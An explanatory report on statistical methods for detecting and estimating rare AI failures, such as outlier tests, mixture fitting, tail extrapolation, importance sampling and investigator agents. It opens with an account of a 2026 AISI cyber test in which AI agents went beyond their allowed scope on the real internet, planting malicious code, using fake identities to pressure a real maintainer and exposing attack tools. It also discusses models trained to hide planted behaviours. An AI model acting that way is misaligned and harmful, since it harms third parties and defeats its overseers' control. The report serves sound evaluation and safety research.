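One such case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Each model had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software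 project and used fake identities to press a real maintainer to approve it.

The average is 0.16 actions per run. If each action had been equally likely to occur in any run, independently of the others, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

$$122\left[1-\left(\tfrac{121}{122}\right)^{19}\right]\approx 18$$

The chance of ten or fewer is below one in ten million.

Part of that concentration comes from mixing different models, but the actions were also concentrated within one model's runs. Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places them in nine of that model's 43 runs. If those actions had occurred independently, they would have fallen in about 14 runs, and the chance of nine or fewer would have been about one in 3,000.

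The calculation rules out independent actions at a uniform rate because, as AISI describes them, the 19 cases are a few connected behaviours, mostly one agent's sustained line of activity. The count of that agent's actions also depends on how the investigators divided up what it did. Creating a fake account and posting a comment from it could count as one action or two. The number of affected runs is less arbitrary, so 10 in 122 is a better measure of how often something went wrong.

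A count of affected runs doesn't measure severity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs separately exposed attack tools to the internet through tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from outside. The count gives each of those runs the same weight as the campaign against the maintainer.

### What the split between the models shows

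The only other model with unsanctioned actions was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two in one of its 35 runs. If all 19 actions were independent and equally likely to occur in any of the two models' runs, Mythos 5 would account for at least 17 of them only about 0.16% of the time. Counting runs instead of actions weakens the evidence. If both models were equally likely to take any unsanctioned actions in a run, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs 1.7% of the time.

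Even that figure is valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, GPT-5.6 Sol's run was one of those that picked up an access token left by Mythos 5. Without the token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have had no affected runs, and Mythos 5 might have had fewer than nine.

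Test conditions could also matter. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the task seemed impossible without going out of scope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models go out of scope in 30% of misconfigured runs and never in the others. If 30 of Mythos 5's runs and three of GPT-5.6 Sol's had the faulty prompt, we would expect nine out-of-scope runs from Mythos 5 and 0.9 from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the models behave identically. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Mythos 5 also went out of scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. A fair comparison would count out-of-scope runs separately for each combination of model, network and prompt, and would prevent any run from finding what another had left.

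Anthropic later compared models by replaying a run from one point in its transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. This is much better evidence of a difference between models than 17 to 2. But the replays started partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so 83% is not the rate for a fresh run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even where it stated, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other providers, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

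### Looking for a second peak in scores

Counts of failures require a line between passing and failing. For continuous scores, such as accuracy or loss, Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak without needing such a line. It works as follows:

1. Sort the scores and plot the share of scores at or below each value.
2. Find the closest curve that a distribution with one peak could have. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
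3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This gap is the dip.
4. Compare it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. For 100 scores, about 5% of those samples have a dip above 0.047.

Zhao and colleagues used this test to confirm that the losses of their 80 Qwen models formed more than one cluster.

The test assumes independent scores on a continuous scale. If a judge gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 10, each value forms its own spike, and the test may detect several peaks in an ordinary set of scores.

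The dip test is also a poor way to find small minorities. A distant cluster with a share $\varepsilon$ of the scores adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the dip, because a one-peaked curve can pass halfway up the step that the cluster creates. If 97 runs score 0.95 and three score 0, the dip is 0.015, less than a third of the 0.047 threshold for 100 scores. When the 97 ordinary scores vary, random unevenness adds to the dip, but if they are bell-shaped the total will rarely reach the threshold. In a sample of 100, a tight, distant cluster needs about ten members to be detected reliably by its own contribution. With 1,000 scores, the threshold falls to about 0.015, and a share of about 3% is enough.

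Someone who sorts the 100 scores and reads the five lowest outputs will find all three zeros. The dip test is more useful for large clusters, where it helps show whether the results fall into two groups or merely vary a lot.

### Fitting a mixture

A fitted mixture estimates each cluster's share and centre, which the dip test doesn't provide. The usual method starts by guessing the share, mean and standard deviation of two bell curves. For each score $x_i$, it calculates the probability that the score belongs to the smaller component:

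$$r_i=\frac{\varepsilon f_1(x_i)}{(1-\varepsilon)f_0(x_i)+\varepsilon f_1(x_i)}$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the heights of the two curves at $x_i$. It then recalculates the shares, means and standard deviations, using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

Two curves always fit at least as well as one, so the tester has to penalise the extra parameters. Under a common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, the tester chooses two curves for 100 scores only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 6.9. Three scores in 100 can meet that requirement if they lie a little over four standard deviations from the rest, but not if they lie only three away. Mixture fitting can detect a much smaller minority than the dip test because it assumes much more about the shape of the clusters.

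Assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve can cause false alarms. Scores with an upper limit of 1 often bunch near the top with a long tail below, and two bell curves may fit this single skewed group better than one. The tester would then mistake the tail for a minority. The fitting can also break down when several scores are identical. The fit of a curve centred on three scores of zero improves without limit as the curve narrows, so the tester needs to set a minimum width.

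### Grouping answers by meaning

Text answers have no natural order, so the tester can't pick out the lowest ones to read. The tester can instead group answers with the same meaning and count the answers in each group. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a widely used way of doing this in 2023. It uses a model to check whether a new answer and one answer from each existing group follow from each other. The new answer joins a group if they do, and starts its own if it matches none.

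Grouping answers by meaning can reveal a minority of one in 100 if the comparisons are correct. Each comparison checks whether two answers imply each other, so it would separate "The drug is safe" from "The drug is not safe", which an embedding model might place close together. If 100 answers have only two meanings, comparing each answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer than 200 two-way comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

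When answers are grouped by meaning, mistakes in the comparisons limit which minorities can be found. If the model comparing them wrongly rejects 2% of paraphrases, about two of 98 answers with the same meaning will end up outside the main group, as many as in a real minority of two. The method also assumes that one answer can represent its whole group. Long answers are harder to group, because two essays with the same conclusion rarely follow from each other in every detail. Comparing only their conclusions avoids this problem but misses a dangerous remark elsewhere in the text.

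Clustering embeddings scales better to thousands of answers, though k-means may split a large group before it separates a small one. Density-based methods group answers in crowded regions and leave the rest unassigned. If the tester sets the minimum cluster size to five, a minority of two answers will be left unassigned, so the unassigned answers are worth reading.

### Summaries that keep the tail

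Once the tester has found a minority, the published summary should make it visible. One option is a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile. Another is the mean of the worst 5% of scores, which people in finance call expected shortfall. If $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the sorted scores and $k$ is 5% of their number, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_{(i)}$$

The table applies both to 1,000 runs that score either 0.95 or 0.

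| Runs that score 0 | Mean | 5th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.9405 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.9215 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the worst 5% falls as soon as failures appear, while the 5th percentile stays at 0.95 until failures make up 5% of the runs. Beyond that point, each measure gives the same value for 100 failures as for 500. In a sample of 100, the mean of the worst 5% depends on only five scores, so it is noisy. It is 0.76 with one zero, 0.38 with three and 0 with five.

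When results form distinct clusters, counts for each cluster are clearer than any of these figures. For the drug question, the summary could state that 98 answers call the drug safe and two call it unsafe, and include one full example of each. For training runs, Zhao and colleagues reported the share of successful runs and their mean accuracy. For a single case given to an ensemble, the equivalent is a measure of how much the members disagree. Banerjee and colleagues used such a measure to choose cases for human review.

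### How to avoid finding a minority that isn't there

The worst results in any large set can look bad just by chance. If all 100 prompts in the opening example fail 5% of the time, the worst five will still fail on about 17% of their samples on average. Before concluding that these five are more likely to fail than the rest, the tester should compare their failure rate with that of the worst five in shuffled data.

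Testing every prompt separately leads to the same mistake. At a 5% significance level, four failures in 20 are enough to flag a prompt, so between one and two prompts will be flagged by chance. Requiring six failures cuts the chance of any false flag to about 3%, but a prompt with a true failure rate of 20% would then be flagged only about one time in five.

Choosing prompts with a low threshold and then testing them on new outputs works better. With a threshold of three failures, the tester would select about 79% of prompts that fail 20% of the time and 7% or 8% of prompts that fail 5% of the time. Generating another 100 outputs for each selected prompt would mostly separate the two groups, because prompts in the first would fail about 20 times and those in the second about five. The new estimate should exclude the original failures, because the tester chose the prompts based on them.

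Clusters of text need a similar check, because k-means divides any set of answers into as many clusters as the tester requests, even if all the answers mean the same thing. An embedding can also group answers by language, length or politeness. If a cluster disappears under a different embedding, it may reflect the first embedding more than the answers.

Some outliers are measurement errors. A broken answer parser can score correct outputs as zero, and a judge that consistently misreads one prompt will make the model appear to fail on it every time. The overdispersion test can't distinguish these errors from real faults in the model, so someone has to read the outputs, and keep the original results after correcting the scores.

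Reading the runs can be the largest part of the work. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI's 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, and that the institute has begun scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour. If the earlier runs were as long on average, they would contain about 70 million messages. AISI reviewed the 122 runs with an automated scan followed by expert reading. Such a scan makes the work manageable, but the experts also need to read a random sample of the runs it doesn't flag, to estimate how many unsanctioned actions it misses.

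## How can failures too rare to appear in the sample be estimated or found?

Reading every output in a sample can't reveal a failure that none of them contains. If 1,000 outputs include no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which allows 3,000 failures in a million requests. A developer may want to know how many failures to expect, or what one would look like. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, call these aims rare event estimation and rare event exploration.

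Being able to estimate a failure's probability doesn't guarantee being able to find an input that causes it, or the reverse. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of $2^{-256}$. Conversely, a search may find a prompt that makes a chatbot fail without showing how often users will send such a prompt.

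### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that passes a test can still have a small chance of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast how the riskiest query will behave in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw $m$ queries from the traffic that the model will receive.
2. Estimate each query's failure probability $p$. If the failure is one specific sentence, the model's own token probabilities give $p$ without any sampling.
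3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. It is −1.93 when $p$ is 0.001 and 0.37 when $p$ is one half.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$.
5. For a deployment of $n$ queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of $1/n$. This is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which converts back to a failure probability.

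The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest query in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time and the line has a slope of −3, so that each thousandfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\ln p$ by ten.

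| Number of queries | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

A test with one output for each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

Many queries that each rarely fail can together make a failure likely. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this overall chance and the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, as well as the failure probability of the riskiest query.

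They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. For comparison, they also forecast from a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

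| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 100 queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. It probably does worse because the many ordinary queries determine its mean and standard deviation, and therefore its forecast for the few extreme ones.

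The line's forecasts are still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. Because the line depends on only ten scores, it can change a lot from one evaluation set to the next.

Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, though a model could word the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these failures were much more common, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

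Another test used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, with 100,000 sets of instructions for the model. Jones and colleagues forecast how often the instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned answer when none of those in the evaluation set had done so. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude with the line and 4.10 with the log-normal fit.

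### Weighting outputs from a less safe model

Plain sampling can't measure a failure probability of one in a million without millions of outputs. Importance sampling instead draws outputs from a proposal, a different distribution in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of output $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the proposal's, the estimate from $k$ outputs is

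$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, and its failures are split evenly between kinds A and B. The table compares two proposals that each fail about half the time.

| | Original probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
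| Kind B | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

With the balanced proposal, 100 outputs contain about 50 failures, so the estimate is about $50\times0.0002/100=0.0001$, which is correct. Its standard error is 0.00001. Plain sampling would need about a million outputs to be as precise.

With the lopsided proposal, 99% of 100-output samples contain no failures of kind B, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In nearly all the remaining samples, one failure of kind B raises the estimate to about 0.005, 50 times the true value. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the estimate is right on average. But someone who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low, and nothing in the sample will show that anything is missing.

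Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If a proposal makes every token in a 1,000-token answer just 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 1/21,000.

### How well does importance sampling work?

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input, such as a string of English words or a piece of Python code, would make a small transformer choose a particular next token. The transformers had one, two or four layers and always chose their most probable next token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then limited each method to 65,536 model runs.

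Importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token. Other methods extrapolated from the model's activations. One of these split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling, which would almost never have produced the token.

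*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) questions this ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice, to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened. The method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It was more accurate than the earlier activation method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates were penalized much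 more, because it tended to overestimate.

Later work estimates how often a model fails on a single fixed query when its outputs are sampled at random. Angell and colleagues used the original model with a steering vector as their proposal. To keep the importance weights stable, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates of how often outputs were harmful generally matched those from plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they compared the two methods only on queries that produced at least one failure in 10,000 plain samples, so this doesn't test the estimates for the rarest failures.

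An accurate estimate of how often a model fails on one request may be far off when the same request is worded slightly differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, the estimated failure probability often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite.

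Much rarer failures can also be estimated, at least for small models and simple events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by adjusting the model's weights. They reward outputs that come closer to the failure, so they don't need an example of it to start, and they limit the changes when the importance weights become unstable. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently. For events such as particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal. After training, 128 samples from the smaller model typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 in 95%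 of repetitions.

Some methods avoid a separate proposal model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift their sampling towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in failure. They choose these outputs using the model's internal representations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a splitting method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It starts from a specified distribution of prompts and moves in stages towards those that make the model consume more resources. The tests covered ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

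### A kind of failure that the evaluation never met

All of these methods can miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose a certain kind of query makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic. An evaluation of $m$ queries includes none of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or about $e^{-m\varepsilon}$, and a deployment of $N$ queries includes at least one with probability about $1-e^{-N\varepsilon}$. If the two sets are independent, the chance that the kind is absent from the evaluation but present in deployment is about

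$$e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\varepsilon}\right)$$

The table uses an evaluation of 1,000 queries and a deployment of a million.

| Share of traffic | Expected number in deployment | Chance of appearing only in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

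The developer would need about 30,000 evaluation queries to have a 95% chance of including a kind that makes up one query in 10,000.

A curve fitted to ordinary queries can't reveal a rare, separate kind of query that fails much more often. In the earlier extrapolation example, the line forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fail 23% of the time. If one query in 10,000 belongs to such a kind and fails 90% of the time, the deployment will contain about ten of them, and the riskiest query will fail at least 90% of the time. The evaluation most likely included none of these queries, so its ten scores and the fitted line would be the same if they didn't exist.

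In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) makes the same argument about programs that language models write to simulate a physical system. In one experiment, a simulated cart could hit a wall, but the sampled runs often didn't reach it. When they didn't, a program that left out the wall matched them perfectly and passed the test, but a planner using that program kept driving the cart into the wall. Aguilar Martín notes that prior knowledge or the system's specification could still reveal the missing rule, even though the sample can't.

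Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that Jones and colleagues' method also underestimates risk on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The cause could be a kind of prompt missing from the sample or a single distribution whose highest scores rise faster than a straight line, but the underestimates alone don't show which.

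### Training a model to have a more predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the evaluation set, compare its forecast with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

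A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each update that would lower a prompt's risk. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The main language-model test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model just to leak less and correcting the forecasts afterwards each reduced it by a factor of less than six.

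The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, but it fell by about as much when the researchers simply trained the model to leak less. At such tiny probabilities, the better forecast has little practical value.

A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, is a more useful test because it leaves some risk to forecast. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

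None of this solves the problem of unknown kinds of failure. The training prompts included the optimised attacks, and the tests on new passwords used the same kinds of attack. Developers can include an unknown kind of attack in the training set only by luck. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend the method mainly for repeated forecasts on new sets of similar tasks.

They chose extrapolation over importance sampling partly because importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous. This matters most for agents with access to real systems, because a failure during sampling could do damage.

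### Searching for an example

Researchers can search for rare prompts directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary traffic. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called investigators, to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model. They collected the target's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigators to predict each prompt from its reply. They then rewarded the investigators for prompts that made the chosen reply more likely. In later rounds, they penalised prompts similar to those already found, because the investigators otherwise tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence.

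To find false statements, the researchers gave the investigator 3,600 common misconceptions and let it choose the best of 25 prompts for each. The target, Llama-3.1 8B, supported the misconception in 85% of cases. The success rate was 81% for a set of aberrant behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. An investigator that had only learned to work backwards from replies reached 82% on the misconceptions and 76% on the aberrant behaviours. The later training therefore raised the success rates only slightly, but it made the prompts more varied.

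Both rates depend on the judge, which was the same model as the target and may have shared its mistakes. Some successes are also debatable. One prompt tried to get the target to support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. It described such a transformation in the first person, and the target continued the story. That could be role-play rather than a false belief, so someone has to read the examples before counting them as failures.

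### Testing the search on planted behaviours

When an investigator finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have missed something. Researchers can measure how often a search misses by planting behaviours in models and checking whether the investigator identifies them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

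The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many replies whose openings were written for the model | 51.6% |
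| Chat and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used another language model to write varied inputs in bulk. When the investigator had to write these inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Petri's transcripts lowered the overall success rate, but for a tendency to defer to users they raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. For a concern with animal welfare, they lowered it from 60 to 37. Someone who chose tools by the overall average would have rejected one that raised the success rate for deference.

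Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuations succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. They helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and the gains largely disappeared when those models also had stronger training against confessing. A real hidden behaviour might resemble either case or neither.

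A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an investigator finds it 58% of the time if it exists and never reports one that doesn't. After one unsuccessful search, there is still a 30% chance that the model has the behaviour. The chance could be higher for a rare failure, which may be harder to find than the behaviours planted in AuditBench. AuditBench mostly tests whether an investigator can recognise a general tendency, and several of its planted behaviours appear in ordinary replies.

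### From an example to a frequency

One confirmed example proves that a failure is possible. To work out how often it will happen, a developer also needs to know how often each prompt will occur:

$$\text{overall failure rate}=\sum_c \Pr(c)\,p_c$$

Here $\Pr(c)$ is the share of requests that use prompt $c$, and $p_c$ is that prompt's failure probability. Repeated sampling can measure $p_c$ for a prompt that a search has found, but the search doesn't measure $\Pr(c)$. A prompt that always fails will cause about 1,000 failures in a million requests if it accounts for one request in 1,000, but none if nobody sends it. Similarly, the 85% success rate on misconceptions is the share of misconceptions for which the investigator found a working prompt, not the rate at which users would receive false answers.

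Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and may also miss common ones that lie outside the area searched.

Wu and Hilton note that a search can become an importance sampling method if the searcher can calculate how much more likely each prompt is in the search than in ordinary traffic. Suppose 30% of the prompts from a search cause a failure, and each of those is a million times more likely in the search. The estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic is then $0.3/1{,}000{,}000$, or three in ten million. This estimate leaves out failures that the search was unlikely to reach.

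An example can also expose a kind of failure that an evaluation missed. The developer can then search past traffic for similar requests. If 50 of 500,000 logged requests are similar and the model fails on 40% of outputs for them, this kind of request would cause about 40 failures per million requests. The estimate would be too low if the search missed requests with unfamiliar wording. It would also stop being valid if someone published the prompt and people began using it deliberately.
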